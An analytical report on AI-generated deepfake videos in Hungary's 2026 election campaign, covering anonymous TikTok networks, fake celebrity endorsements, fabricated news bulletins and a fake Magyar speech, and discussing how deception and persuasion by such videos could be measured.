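# TikTok deepfakes in Hungary's 2026 election campaign and how convincing they were

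## The election and what counts as a convincing fake

Hungary elected a new parliament on 12 April 2026. In the months before the vote, anonymous TikTok accounts posted videos made with generative AI, most of them favouring the governing party, Fidesz. Some showed a celebrity or politician saying things they had never said. Others imitated news bulletins. It is hard to say how convincing the videos were, because "convincing" can refer to several different effects, and good evidence for one often does little to establish another.

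### The parties and their claims

Viktor Orbán led Fidesz and had been prime minister since 2010. He called his project "illiberal Christian democracy". According to Than (2026), in the Reuters article *What's at stake in Hungary's parliamentary election?*, this meant in practice hostility to immigration, appeals to traditional family values, curbs on independent media and a continuing dispute with the European Union. His challenger, Péter Magyar, was a Fidesz insider who broke with the party in early 2024, during a scandal over a presidential pardon linked to child abuse. Within months he had made Tisza (the Respect and Freedom Party) the main opposition force.

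Tisza, itself a centre-right party, campaigned against corruption, a stagnant economy and poor public services, and promised to recover frozen EU money. CSIS's *What Is at Stake in Hungary's Election?* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, attributes much of Magyar's appeal to his being a conservative whom voters saw as largely untouched by corruption. Tisza won the election and Magyar became prime minister.

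Hungary has only 9.5 million people, but many EU foreign policy decisions need every member state's consent, and Orbán made use of that. In early 2026, his government was blocking a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine. An Orbán defeat could release the loan and deprive Russia of its closest ally in the EU, according to The Star's *Hungarians vote in landmark election closely watched by EU, Russia, US* (2026). The Trump administration openly backed Orbán, and right-wing populists elsewhere in Europe saw him as a leading figure.

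Orbán presented the vote as a choice between war and peace. He said Magyar would obey Brussels and drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. The Reuters reporter Anita Komuves noted that Tisza said it wanted peace and would not send weapons or troops to Ukraine. Fidesz also warned that Magyar would give Hungarian money to Ukraine, speed up its accession to the EU and send Hungarian soldiers to the front. Sadecki and Iwański (2026) point out in *A dispute with Ukraine fuels Orbán's election campaign* that Magyar had advocated none of these things.

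The energy claim had slightly more basis. Orbán's governments had capped household energy prices with large subsidies, and Fidesz said Tisza would abandon cheap Russian energy and push bills up. Tisza did plan to end dependence on Russian energy, but only by 2035, and its manifesto promised to "maintain and expand" the price cap (Gabbatiss, 2026, *What Magyar's defeat of Orbán in Hungary means for climate and energy*). The Polish institute IES (2026) recorded that Magyar's side called an immediate halt to Russian imports unrealistic because "you cannot change geography".

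Taxes were another theme. In September 2025 a pro-government outlet published a 600-page document as Tisza's official programme. Tisza disowned it at once, and *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary's High-Stakes Election* (Szelényi, 2026) reports credible signs that an AI model had written it. The government still mailed a questionnaire about the supposed "Tisza tax" to every household.

These claims reached Hungarians by many routes. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) by ODIHR, the election observation body of the security organisation OSCE, describes state bodies and state-owned companies echoing the ruling party's messages, and public media favouring the government. Someone who saw the war claim in a TikTok video had very probably already seen it on a billboard or on television, so it is difficult to attribute their belief in it to the video.

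### How AI-generated video entered the campaign

Fidesz and its allies had occasionally used AI-generated images since 2023 and began using them in earnest in spring 2025, according to *Fidesz and AI*, an August 2025 article by the Hungarian news site Telex. In June, during a postal ballot on Ukraine's bid to join the EU, state television broadcast an AI-generated clip of Hungarian soldiers leaving to fight in Ukraine and coming home in caskets. The news agency AFP found the same clip running as a Facebook advertisement.

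The National Resistance Movement, a campaign group that backed Fidesz, spent more than €1.5 million from 15 June promoting its posts on Facebook and YouTube. AFP calculated that this was more than any other political organisation in the EU spent. The group's videos, mostly unlabelled, ridiculed Magyar or showed invented citizens complaining about his supposed plans. One showed him sailing down the Tisza river in a plastic bathtub with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

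László Palkovics, the government's commissioner for AI, defended such material on the grounds that everyone could see it was AI-generated. Telex disagreed, citing the comments under the videos. It also guessed at why so many of the videos looked crude. If a small effort yields a fake that fools a tenth of the population, and a thousand times the effort yields one that fools half, a sensible campaign would make many low-effort fakes. Telex invented these numbers for illustration, but the reasoning seems right, so we can infer little from poor quality about how seriously a campaign took its videos.

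The opposition used AI too, but the fact-checking site Lakmusz found nothing from opposition parties in volumes like those on the government's side. Magyar once posted an unlabelled fake photo of himself in combat uniform as a joke. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary*, a briefing based on Lakmusz's work, mentions a media outlet's series of AI-generated videos repeating a message of the Democratic Coalition, a smaller opposition party.

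### The end of paid political advertising

Until autumn 2025, Hungarian parties could pay to reach voters on the large platforms. Google stopped running political ads in the EU on 22 September 2025 (PPC Land, *Google Ads API enforces new EU political advertising declarations*). *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) had announced the move ten months earlier and said it would also cover paid political promotions on YouTube. Meta, which owns Facebook, followed on 6 October (Meta, *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025).

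Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU because they judged its regulation on political advertising unworkable. The regulation, in force from 10 October 2025, does not ban these ads, though people often say it does. It requires advertisers to disclose who paid for a political ad and restricts how they target it.

TikTok had no political ads to give up because it had refused them since 3 October 2019, when Chandlee (2019) wrote in *Understanding our policies around paid ads* that they did not fit the experience the company wanted to offer. TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections* (2025), the version of the rule in force during the campaign, also forbids paying creators to make political content but allows anyone to post it unpaid. Meta also let politicians post unpaid content.

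An unpaid post reaches people only when followers share it or the platform's recommendation system shows it to them. Most such posts reach few people, so a campaign that relies on them needs a lot of material that people will watch and share. Generative AI makes this material cheap to produce. By March 2026 parties and candidates were relying mainly on unpaid content, according to ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026). Krekó, Demény and colleagues argue in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that Fidesz adapted to the loss of advertising by flooding social media, above all with emotionally charged AI-generated content.

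The end of advertising may well explain why Fidesz came to depend more on AI-generated video, but not why it started using it, because the party took it up in spring 2025, while ads were still on sale. Some advertising also continued after the cut-off. EDMO reports that the National Resistance Movement still spent at least 24 million forints (about €62,000) on Meta's platforms in the following month, though the overall volume of political ads fell. The parties themselves campaigned mostly on Facebook, while the TikTok videos came largely from accounts that hid who ran them.

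### AI-generated videos, deepfakes and labels

A video is AI-generated if a generative AI model made all or part of it, whether or not it shows a real person. "Deepfake" is a narrower term for an AI-generated or AI-altered video or recording that realistically shows a real person, or that presents an invented person or event as real. The clip of soldiers in caskets was AI-generated, but it was not a deepfake to a viewer who understood it as a warning about the future.

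Neither definition depends on whether a clip is labelled as AI-generated. In October 2025 a Fidesz spokesman, Balázs Németh, played a clip on his talk show in which Magyar smashes a cardboard figure of Orbán on stage. Magyar had taken the real figure to rallies, but an AI model had added the smashing, and Németh told his audience this. The Fidesz parliamentary group then posted an excerpt, edited so that the presenters seemed to be discussing a genuine recording, as Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) documented. The clip was a deepfake both times, but viewers of the excerpt had less chance of knowing it.

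An AI label is not a reliable guide to how realistic a video is. The same month, Orbán's political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation), posted a lifelike video of an invented Tisza activist sending people from the party's own stand to the Fidesz one. Telex thought that a viewer unfamiliar with the quirks of AI video could easily take it for real. The video carried a small AI label, "MI-infó" (MI is the Hungarian abbreviation for AI), beside the date, but Facebook displayed it only in its mobile app, so people using a web browser saw no warning.

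A National Resistance Movement video from early 2026, by contrast, shows Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, ringing Magyar on a red telephone amid rain and lightning and ordering him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. The video had no AI label, but Lakmusz considered it so plainly artificial that it did not fact-check it. Viktor Orbán shared the video with a caption saying that it was made with AI but "could become reality" after a bad decision on 12 April, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*.

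### Three meanings of "convincing"

Orbán's caption makes sense only if a video can be effective without fooling anyone. People discussing the campaign often missed this. For instance, someone can believe in the false Tisza tax plan without mistaking a fake video for a real one, yet Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary's upcoming election* (2026) offers the plan as a good example of its claim that many Hungarians could not tell AI-generated images from fact.

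A video deceives viewers if they take it for a real recording, and persuades them if they move towards its message, whether or not they think it is real. Whether anyone voted differently as a result is a separate question.

Telex's August article discusses an AI-generated clip of Magyar laughing as he cuts through Hungary's border fence. Its makers would be happy if viewers believed it, but just as happy if viewers knew it was fake and came away thinking that Magyar would do such a thing. In the second case, the clip persuades without deceiving. Some viewers must also be deceived without being persuaded. For example, a Tisza supporter might believe that Magyar really smashed the cardboard Orbán, and approve.

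To measure deception, researchers can show people the fake among genuine videos and ask which are real. Without the genuine videos, a person who calls everything fake would get a perfect score. Comments under a post are weaker evidence because few viewers write them, some accounts may themselves be fake, and "how true!" can refer to either the message or the footage. View counts don't measure deception. Surveys that ask people whether a fake has ever fooled them are useful, but they miss the fakes that respondents never learned were fake.

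Measuring whether a video persuaded people requires comparing viewers with similar people who did not see it, preferably in a randomized experiment. The communication researcher Petra Aczél told AFP that some people will believe even a labelled video with visible glitches because they react to it emotionally. This is plausible, and such an experiment could test it.

An ordinary opinion poll cannot show whether a fake convinced people. On 18 February 2026 (a date confirmed by Eurochild's *AI war video in Hungary's campaign sparks child rights concerns*, 2026), the Budapest branch of Fidesz posted an AI-generated video in which a little girl waits for her father while soldiers execute him at the front. The next day the 21 Research Centre, a Hungarian pollster, published a survey in which 23% of voters said Tisza would lead Hungary into the war. The figure was 57% among Fidesz voters and practically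 zero among Tisza supporters, Komuves reported. The survey shows who accepted the message but not what effect the video had, because the pollster almost certainly finished most of its interviews before the video appeared, and Fidesz voters had been hearing the claim for months.

The effect on votes is the hardest to measure. Most of that 57% would presumably have voted for Fidesz anyway, so a video could have strengthened their belief without gaining the party any votes. Researchers would need to follow the same voters through the campaign, recording what they saw and how their choice changed, or find places where exposure differed for reasons unrelated to politics. The district of the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, would be a poor test. Obscure Facebook pages ran AI-generated war videos as ads aimed at voters there, but EDMO's briefing also lists ads supporting Tuzson, ads attacking the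 Tisza candidate and ads promoting minor opposition candidates, so an unusual result in the district could have had any of several causes. The national result doesn't isolate the videos' effect either. Fidesz lost, but it might have lost by more without them, or by less.

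## The fake Jake Paul videos

Some of the campaign deepfakes used foreign celebrities. Jake Paul is an American YouTube star who became a professional boxer. By mid-March 2026, an anonymous TikTok account called "Hunywood", apparently a pun on Hollywood, had posted AI-generated videos in which Paul and the film stars Johnny Depp and Leonardo DiCaprio disparaged Péter Magyar.

### What Hunywood posted

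In *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán*, Lee and Roache (2026) counted 13 videos of Paul, Depp and DiCaprio on the account, with 105,000 total views by 17 March. They were writing for NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sources and tracks false claims. They found no public record of any of the three commenting on the Hungarian election, and the men's representatives did not answer NewsGuard's emails.

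The videos had a small audience, averaging about 8,000 views each. If every view had come from a different person in Hungary, they would have reached about 1% of the population. The true share is almost certainly lower because views include repeat plays. Hunywood was one of 34 accounts in the NewsGuard report and received only about 1% of their roughly 10 million combined views. Lee and Roache do not break down Hunywood's views by celebrity, so the Paul videos could account for most of them or very few.

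The clip they describe in most detail shows Depp in a restaurant, talking to the camera. "The electricity was so cheap in this luxury restaurant," he says, warning that this will change if Magyar comes to power. The clip got 13,000 views in two days, well above the account's average.

The clip is a weak argument about energy policy. Orbán's price cap was for households, not luxury restaurants, and diners don't normally know what a restaurant pays for electricity. The clip makes more sense as a joke in which a rich American at an expensive restaurant is impressed by the power bill. The joke is built around a Fidesz campaign claim, and viewers who laugh at it still hear that Magyar means higher prices, probably not for the first time.

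Depp filmed parts of *Modi*, a 2024 film he directed, in Budapest, so a viewer might well believe that he had eaten there. It is much harder to believe that he had developed views on Hungarian electricity prices. The videos on the account also carried AI labels, and a viewer who noticed the label would usually have concluded that Depp had never said any of this.

The label might fail even then, because it can mean that someone used AI to alter a video, including by dubbing a real speaker into another language. A viewer who saw a labelled Depp speaking Hungarian might think that AI had translated something he really said. This is only a possibility, since Lee and Roache quote the clip in English and do not record its language.

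The labels also didn't show who was behind the videos. Hunywood's operator disclosed the use of AI but stayed anonymous, and TikTok told NewsGuard that the accounts in the report were part of a covert influence operation.

### Why a boxer with no link to Hungary

NewsGuard could not trace who ran the accounts, so any explanation for the choice of Paul is partly guesswork. His fame must have been a factor. He has no apparent link to Hungary, but major Hungarian media regularly cover him, according to Lee and Roache. Scientific American's *Jake Paul’s Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace* reports that his 2024 fight against Mike Tyson was the most streamed sporting event ever.

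Fake Jake Paul videos were also an established joke on TikTok by then, and Paul had encouraged it. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. Complex's *Jake Paul Turned Himself Into an AI Cameo* explains that users could create a "cameo" by recording themselves once and confirming their identity, after which other people could put their likeness into new videos. Paul let anyone use his. TikTok soon filled with clips of him robbing a cosmetics shop in a sequined dress, shoplifting from Taco Bell and giving makeup tutorials.

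On 8 October Paul posted a TikTok video threatening to sue anyone who spread deepfakes of him doing things he would never do. As he spoke, he clumsily put on makeup, which many of the fakes had shown him doing. The next day he announced that he was an investor in OpenAI and "the first celebrity NIL cameo user" (NIL stands for name, image and likeness). He said that videos using his likeness had received more than a billion views in six days, a figure that he, as an investor, had a reason to advertise.

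Fortune (2025) mentions a report that Paul continued the joke by posting an AI-generated video of himself having a meltdown at a Starbucks, with a caption complaining that someone had filmed it. Creative Artists Agency, which represents many film stars, was much less relaxed about Sora and said the app exposed its clients to "significant risk". On 16 October OpenAI removed videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, contrasts Paul with the estates of historical figures, which have generally fought such uses of a likeness.

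Paul had agreed to let strangers make him look ridiculous, but nothing suggests that he agreed to campaign against Magyar. The Scientific American article had warned that people who consent to a digital double could still be harmed by malicious prompts, or by someone stealing their image and using it elsewhere.

Lee and Roache do not name the tool Hunywood used to make its Paul videos. The dates would allow for Sora. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026, a week after NewsGuard's count, that it was closing the app, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The app kept running until 26 April, two weeks after the election, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

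Other tools could produce celebrities too. The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over"* describes a viral 15-second clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting. The filmmaker Ruairi Robinson, who posted it, said it came from a two-line prompt in Seedance 2, an app from ByteDance, which created TikTok. Hunywood's makers also faked Depp and DiCaprio, and there is no sign that either actor had offered his likeness to Sora users. The makers could also have taken an existing fake of Paul and replaced the sound.

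Whichever tool they used, the craze of October 2025 probably affected how people saw later fakes of Paul. Anyone who remembered it had good reason to suspect a strange new video of him. But Paul had deliberately made real and fake videos harder to tell apart by imitating the fakes in his own videos and posting clips captioned "Which one is AI?" Complex says that even fans couldn't tell which clips were fake, though it cites no test of this. Absurd behaviour is also a much weaker clue that a video is fake with Paul than with most celebrities. It is unknown how many Hungarian TikTok users had seen any of this.

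### The singing Fidesz voters

Another video reportedly shows a fake Paul with elderly Fidesz voters who sing to Orbán. There are no reliable details about who posted it, what language the people in it use, how many views it had or whether it carried an AI label. Lee and Roache do not mention it, so there is no good reason to attribute it to Hunywood.

It is also unclear whether the singers were real people. Someone may have inserted Paul into footage of voters singing at a real gathering, or an AI model may have generated the whole scene, including the crowd. In the second case, a viewer might recognise Paul as a fake but still believe that a group of pensioners had serenaded the prime minister, since people looking at a celebrity may not pay much attention to the faces behind him.

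The video also can't be assumed to support Fidesz. Voters singing affectionately to their leader would suit a parody as well as a Fidesz supporter's video, and Orbán's opponents had already used AI to make fake supporters for him. EDMO reports, citing the Budapest research institute Political Capital, that a website close to the opposition Democratic Coalition, Ellenszél, published AI-generated videos of people saying they would vote for Orbán. The videos were part of a campaign against voting rights for Hungarian dual citizens living abroad, so their makers presumably wanted these declarations of support to annoy viewers.

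Telex also mentions outright satire by a YouTube channel called Éájország, which was mocking Fidesz with such videos by summer 2025. The Record's *TikTok removes covert networks ahead of Hungary vote as disinformation concerns grow* says that the covert networks TikTok removed had posted content targeting Fidesz as well as material critical of Tisza.

The scene could flatter Fidesz voters or make fun of them. The song's words, the caption and the account's other posts would probably show which. Without them, the video is weak evidence about Fidesz's campaign, and its effect on viewers is even harder to judge.

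### Endorsement or entertainment

A false endorsement works only if viewers believe that Paul really spoke and care what he thinks about Hungary. Some viewers probably were deceived. The Trump administration was openly backing Orbán, so an American celebrity doing the same would not have seemed absurd, and someone scrolling quickly can miss a label.

Hunywood's view count limits how many people its videos could have fooled. If each of its 105,000 views came from a different person and one in ten of them thought the clip was real, about 10,000 people would have believed in a fake endorsement from one of three celebrities. The one-in-ten rate is invented. Most of those people would still have had little reason to take a boxer's or an actor's advice on who should govern Hungary.

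Attention seems a more realistic aim. According to Scientific American, Paul lets everyone generate videos of him because attention is scarce online and the videos bring him more of it. An obscure account that cannot buy political advertising also struggles to get attention, and a famous face gives people a reason to stop scrolling.

The rest of the network supports this reading. Other accounts in the NewsGuard report posted videos of vegetables, teddy bears and toddlers complaining about Magyar. Nobody takes a talking vegetable for a real recording, so whoever made those videos must have thought they could be useful without deceiving anyone. The Paul videos may have had much the same purpose, although viewers could mistake the fake Paul for the real one.

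Whether the celebrities attracted attention is less clear. Six fabricated news reports on another account in the network averaged about 64,000 views, roughly eight times the average for Hunywood's videos. This suggests that a famous face was not enough to make a video popular. It doesn't prove that fake news worked better than fake film stars, because the accounts may have differed in other ways, such as how long their videos had been online. View counts also don't show whether people kept watching until the part about Magyar.

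It is even harder to tell whether the videos persuaded the people they amused. *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026), which the human rights group WITNESS submitted to the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, argues that AI-generated content can sway people without fooling them. As evidence, it cites Facebook videos of fathers and husbands going to their deaths at the front. These examples show only that people made such videos, but the mechanism is plausible.

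I find it less plausible for the Hunywood clips. A video of a father dying at the front frightens people about the very thing Fidesz wanted them to fear. Depp's remark about the electricity is more likely to make them laugh, and they may remember him and forget the warning about prices, or decide the warning is as silly as the clip.

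## A Polish strategist's three-day test on TikTok

A Polish political strategist reportedly spent three days on TikTok testing whether Hungarian campaign videos could fool her, and wrote about it in a Polish newspaper in April 2026. Her article isn't among the Hungary headlines that Gazeta Prawna (2026) ran from 7 to 12 April, and no copy turned up elsewhere, so her name, method and findings are missing here.

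The test had some relevance for Polish readers. Radio Kraków's *Węgierski kocioł dezinformacji* ("Hungarian cauldron of disinformation") described Polish internet users as accidental civilians in the Hungarian information battle and reported that Orbán's warnings about the war were also circulating in Polish social media groups.

The test had only one participant, a strategist who was expecting fakes and whose work presumably made her familiar with campaign tricks. Most people scrolling through TikTok don't stop to ask whether each clip is real, so many other viewers might have been fooled even if she spotted nearly every fake.

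A fake that fooled her would be more informative, because less attentive viewers could presumably miss it too. But this depends on how well she knows Hungarian. A foreigner may not notice a stilted phrase or odd accent that a Hungarian would, or know that a politician would never say such a thing.

She would also have trouble grading herself, since she would not notice the fakes that fooled her. Someone else has to establish which clips were AI-generated, ideally without knowing her answers. AI labels aren't enough, since some fakes have none, and any label she could see would give her the answer.

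### Why a test needs real clips

An example with invented numbers shows how much the real clips matter. Two viewers each watch 20 fake clips and 20 real ones. Viewer A flags 18 of the fakes as fake, but also 10 of the real clips. Viewer B flags 14 of the fakes and only 2 of the real clips.

B was better than A at telling fake from real, with 32 correct answers out of 40 (80%) to A's 28 (70%). A caught 18 of the 20 fakes and B caught 14, but A was right about only 10 of the 20 real clips, while B was right about 18. A test that used only fakes would have put A ahead, 90% to 70%.

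A simple measure of that ability is the percentage of fakes a viewer flags minus the percentage of real clips they flag. A scores 90 − 50 = 40 points and B scores 70 − 10 = 60. A viewer who flags every clip or none scores zero, and one who guesses at random scores about zero on average.

False alarms matter even more in an ordinary feed, where most clips are probably genuine. Suppose a feed contains 20 fakes and 180 real clips, and both viewers flag the same percentages as before. A now flags 18 fakes and 90 real clips, so five out of six of A's flags are wrong. B flags 14 fakes and 18 real clips, so slightly more than half of B's flags are wrong. These errors matter in an election because a voter who dismisses genuine footage of a politician is also misinformed.

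Forty clips would be too few to establish that B is the better judge, because luck could easily produce a gap of four correct answers. A study of how deceptive the Hungarian videos were would need many Hungarian viewers and more clips, and ideally it would not tell the viewers beforehand that they were looking for fakes.

### What a new account can show

A three-day test on TikTok could be better evidence of what the feed shows than of whether the videos deceive people. Fact-checkers often start with accounts they have found and count what those accounts post, as Lee and Roache did. Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints*, published two days before the vote, covers a larger network of at least 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages, with at least 3,000 videos. These counts measure how much material was available, but not how much of it TikTok would show someone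 who had just installed the app.

A person with a new account can measure exposure to AI-generated political videos by logging every video the app serves. The log would show how long the first one took to appear and what share of the feed they made up. It should also record which videos were ads. Political Capital (2026) warns that AI-generated political content can get past platforms' filters for political ads.

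The log would cover only one feed, and the strategist's own viewing would change it. TikTok's recommendations depend heavily on what a user watches, so replaying suspicious clips to inspect them will probably bring up more of them. By the third day, her feed might be full of deepfakes largely because she had been looking for them. Her location could matter too, since TikTok may recommend different videos in Warsaw than in Budapest.

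A better test would use several new accounts in Hungary. Some would linger on political videos, while others would spend the same time on every clip. If only the first group's feeds filled up with AI-generated campaign videos, the videos were mainly reaching people who already watched political content. If the second group's feeds filled up too, TikTok was showing the videos to people who had given no sign of wanting them.

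## Realistic fakes of news bulletins, a politician and ordinary people

Some of the campaign's AI-generated videos, unlike the talking vegetables, imitated footage that people see every day and normally trust. They included fake news bulletins on TikTok, a fake speech by Magyar, a war film and street interviews. The speech, film and interviews are documented only on Facebook, but copies may have existed on TikTok, since people often repost clips from one platform to another.

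### The newsreader on BrüsszelÜzem

The TikTok account "BrüsszelÜzem" ("Brussels Operation") was one of 34 anonymous accounts in the network NewsGuard reported on. It posted six fake news reports about Magyar's supposed anger problems, none with an AI label. By 16 March 2026, the six had a total of 385,000 views and 5,400 likes, according to Lee and Roache, who do not say when each was posted.

In one of them, an AI-generated newsreader announces the "extraordinary news" that Magyar has shown his true face, and warns that some viewers may find the footage disturbing. The clips that follow are real and show Magyar at press events, somewhat annoyed by a technical problem. The newsreader then speaks by phone to a behavioural scientist, "Dr. Zoltán Ferenczi", who says this behaviour is often a sign of suppressed aggression and can escalate into physical action. Lee and Roache found no evidence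 that Ferenczi exists.

On their own, the clips would show a man irritated by equipment. The newsreader's warning and Ferenczi's diagnosis present his irritation as something worse, and the real footage probably makes the rest more believable. The accusation was also familiar by then. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), a Political Capital study, describes a National Resistance Movement video from 17 October 2025 in which Magyar sits in a psychiatric isolation room in a straitjacket, muttering to himself. It got 7.4 million plays on Facebook. Few people can have thought this was a real recording, but the bulletins presented much the same idea as news.

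NewsGuard noticed that the newsreader's face stayed unusually still during speech and that the blinking was rapid and unnatural, both visible signs of AI generation. Telex lists other signs that were common in AI video in late 2025, including inaccurate mouth movements, strangely fluid motion, objects that slide over each other and garbled lettering. In Balázs Orbán's video of an invented Tisza activist, mostly the sound seemed unnatural, so anyone watching with the sound off would have missed the best clue.

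These signs are useful but weak evidence of a fake, because real newsreaders also keep their faces fairly still and some people blink a lot. The absence of flaws is even weaker evidence that a video is real, because the tools keep improving. *Szorakozastol a jogsertesig* (2026), published by Hungary's national cybersecurity institute (NKI), warns that increasingly realistic content is making it much harder for people to tell whether AI created it. Some formats also hide flaws. For example, a guest who speaks by phone has no lip movements to check, and people expect a phone line to sound bad.

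A viewer could have done better by ignoring the blinking and comparing the footage with the newsreader's description, which it plainly didn't match. Searching for Ferenczi's name would also have helped. Both checks would have worked just as well if the newsreader had looked perfect, but few people make that effort for a short clip in their feed.

### What the "100 percent" score means

NewsGuard also ran the bulletins through detection software from the company Hive. According to Lee and Roache, the software identified the newsreader and the guest experts in all six videos as AI-generated with "100 percent certainty".

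A detector of this kind is an AI model trained on large numbers of real and AI-generated examples. It learns to tell them apart, usually correctly, by patterns in the image or sound, many of which people can't perceive. It then scores each new clip by how strongly it resembles the AI-generated examples.

A score of 100% doesn't mean that AI made the whole video, since the clips of Magyar in these bulletins were real. The detector can also be wrong at that score, because the figure may be rounded and models like this often give higher scores than their accuracy justifies. Lee and Roache don't report how often the software gives the same score to genuine videos, especially ones that TikTok has compressed, so we can't tell how reliable the score is.

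Like a viewer, a detector will be wrong about a larger share of the clips it flags in an ordinary feed, where most clips are genuine, than among clips that people already have reason to suspect.

There is little reason to doubt that the newsreader was AI-generated. The videos were already suspicious before NewsGuard checked them, because they came from an anonymous account in a coordinated network and featured an expert who had left no trace anywhere else. The six scores are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be, since anything about the newsreader's appearance that misled the software once could have misled it every time.

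The software cannot check whether a report is true. If an actor had read the same script in front of a camera, the detector should have classified the newsreader as real, and the bulletin would have been just as misleading. Some deceptive videos in the campaign needed no AI at all. Fidelitas, the youth organisation of Fidesz, ran a petition against conscription with a clip in which Tisza's defence expert, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, appeared to say that conscription should be reinstated. Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) explains that the clip left out the first half of a sentence in which he said there was currently no need for conscription.

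### Magyar's pension speech

On 28 October 2025, Balázs Orbán posted a 38-second video on Facebook in which Magyar seems to say that the pension system is too generous and that some pensions should be taxed. According to Demény and colleagues, the video had 500,000 views.

Komuves (2025) reports in *Hungary’s opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video* that the video had no AI label, but does not specify whether the check covered Facebook's mobile app. Facebook had shown the label on Balázs Orbán's activist video only in the app, so this video may also have had a label that only app users could see.

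Magyar never gave this speech, but the video's makers did not invent all of the lines. According to the later Hungarian edition of Political Capital's study, the sentences Magyar speaks at the lectern came from people who had, at most, loose ties to Tisza. (In the English edition, they are "associated with the party", which suggests a closer connection.) The video presented other people's opinions as a statement by the party's leader. This may also have made it harder to check, because a viewer who searched for the words could have found similar remarks by someone linked to Tisza. Demény and colleagues note that a court later found Fidesz's claims about Tisza's supposed plans, including the pension cuts, to be false.

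None of the accounts of the video describes a visible flaw. A man speaking at a lectern is probably fairly easy to fake, since few objects move and there is plenty of real footage of Magyar to imitate. The best clue was that it made no political sense for Magyar to announce a pension cut while leading in most polls less than six months before an election. But that clue was little help to the people most likely to believe the video, who had already heard from Fidesz that Tisza was hiding such a plan and could have taken the speech as an admission.

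Another fake of Magyar, posted a week later, was much easier to recognise. On 4 November a Facebook page about Hungarian politics published an eight-second video in which he is wildly annoyed about automated campaign phone calls. The Oversight Board's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált videó egy magyar politikusról* (2026), which announced that the board would review the case, says that his facial expressions and way of speaking make the video look AI-generated. The video got more than 100,000 views and over 3,000 reactions, including more than 1,400 laughing ones. The laughing reactions do not prove that people recognised the fake, since they could also have been laughing at what they thought was a real outburst.

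In the following three weeks, 209 users reported the robocall video, but Meta left it up without a label. The company later told the Oversight Board that it would not have added one even if its policy staff had seen the video at the time, because the video was meant to be funny and appeared well before a critical event such as the April election. The argument about timing would apply even more to the pension speech, which was a week older, but the speech was not a joke. If Meta had relied on timing alone, a politician could have posted a serious fake of an opponent in October and had it circulating for months before the vote.

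Magyar announced on 29 October that he would file a criminal complaint against Balázs Orbán for defamation. Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026) says that he filed it that month. Balázs Orbán replied on Facebook that Magyar wanted to "silence those who uncover their real intentions". He defended the video's message without addressing whether Magyar had said the words.

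The complaint had a plausible legal basis. Section 226/A of Hungary's criminal code covers making a fake sound or video recording that could damage someone's honour, and Political Capital describes it as a response to the misuse of deepfakes. But Gábor Polyák, who heads the media school at Eötvös Loránd University, told Komuves that the courts had not yet ruled on how the law applied to videos like this one. No outcome of the complaint is publicly known, and Political Capital's later edition mentions only Magyar's announcement. The complaint did give the press a reason to report that Magyar disputed the speech, and some viewers will have learned from those reports that it was fake.

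### The execution film

The 33-second war film is the most realistic of the better-known Fidesz videos. It opens with a little girl asking where her father is and when she can see him again. Her mother, cutting mushrooms in the kitchen, says "Soon", and a tear runs down her face. According to Worthy News' *Hungarian Opposition Slams War Execution Video As Orbán Campaign Escalates*, the scene then switches to the father, blindfolded and kneeling beside three other soldiers, and an officer shoots him. A narrator urges viewers not to let others decide their families' fate, mentions the election date and calls Fidesz the safe choice.

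Sources disagree about when the film first appeared. Lakmusz's article gives 18 January, almost certainly a mistake for 18 February. Demény and colleagues, who link to the posts, date the film to 18 February on the page of Fidesz's Budapest branch and to 19 February on the party's main page. Magyar condemned the film on 19 February and is unlikely to have waited a month to do so. The Lakmusz article also gives view counts up to 20 February and calls the film Fidesz's latest AI war video, which further suggests a February release.

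By 10 March the Budapest branch's post had 700,000 plays and the main page's had 818,000. The total equals nearly a fifth of Hungary's roughly 8.1 million registered voters, but far fewer of them may have seen the film, because the count includes repeat plays and people who saw both posts. Plays can greatly exceed the number of viewers. The National Resistance Movement's Christmas video, in which a "Tisza Santa Claus" brings a family harmful presents, got 17 million plays in a country of 9.5 million people. Meta's advertising records show that its ads reached at least 1.9 million different users.

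It is less clear whether Fidesz told the film's first viewers that it was AI-generated. *AI videos fuel rhetoric as Orbán bids for four more years*, a BBC article by Kansara and Pálfi, quotes the video as saying, "The video is an AI video, but the war is really horrible." The video then says that Magyar doesn't want people to see it. That sounds like a reply to his demand that Fidesz take the film down, which Daily News Hungary reported in *Orbán’s Fidesz under fire over sickening AI campaign video*. If so, Fidesz must have added the admission after the first post. The narration that Worthy News quotes does not include the admission.

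The original caption said the scene was "only a nightmare now" but that Brussels was preparing to make it real. It thus disclosed that the execution had not happened, but not how the party had produced the images. When reporters asked about the film, Orbán's chief of staff, Gergely Gulyás, did not deny that Fidesz had used AI, and Reuters confirmed that the makers had used Google's AI models.

Demény and colleagues call the film fully realistic, but most adults who watched to the end probably understood that it was fiction, even if they could not tell whether it used actors or AI. The film cuts from a weeping mother in a kitchen to a firing squad, and then a narrator asks for votes, a style viewers know from cinema and advertising. Hungary also had no troops fighting in Ukraine, and the execution of a captured Hungarian soldier would have been enormous news. Someone who saw only a short excerpt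 of the shooting, without the caption, would have had far fewer clues.

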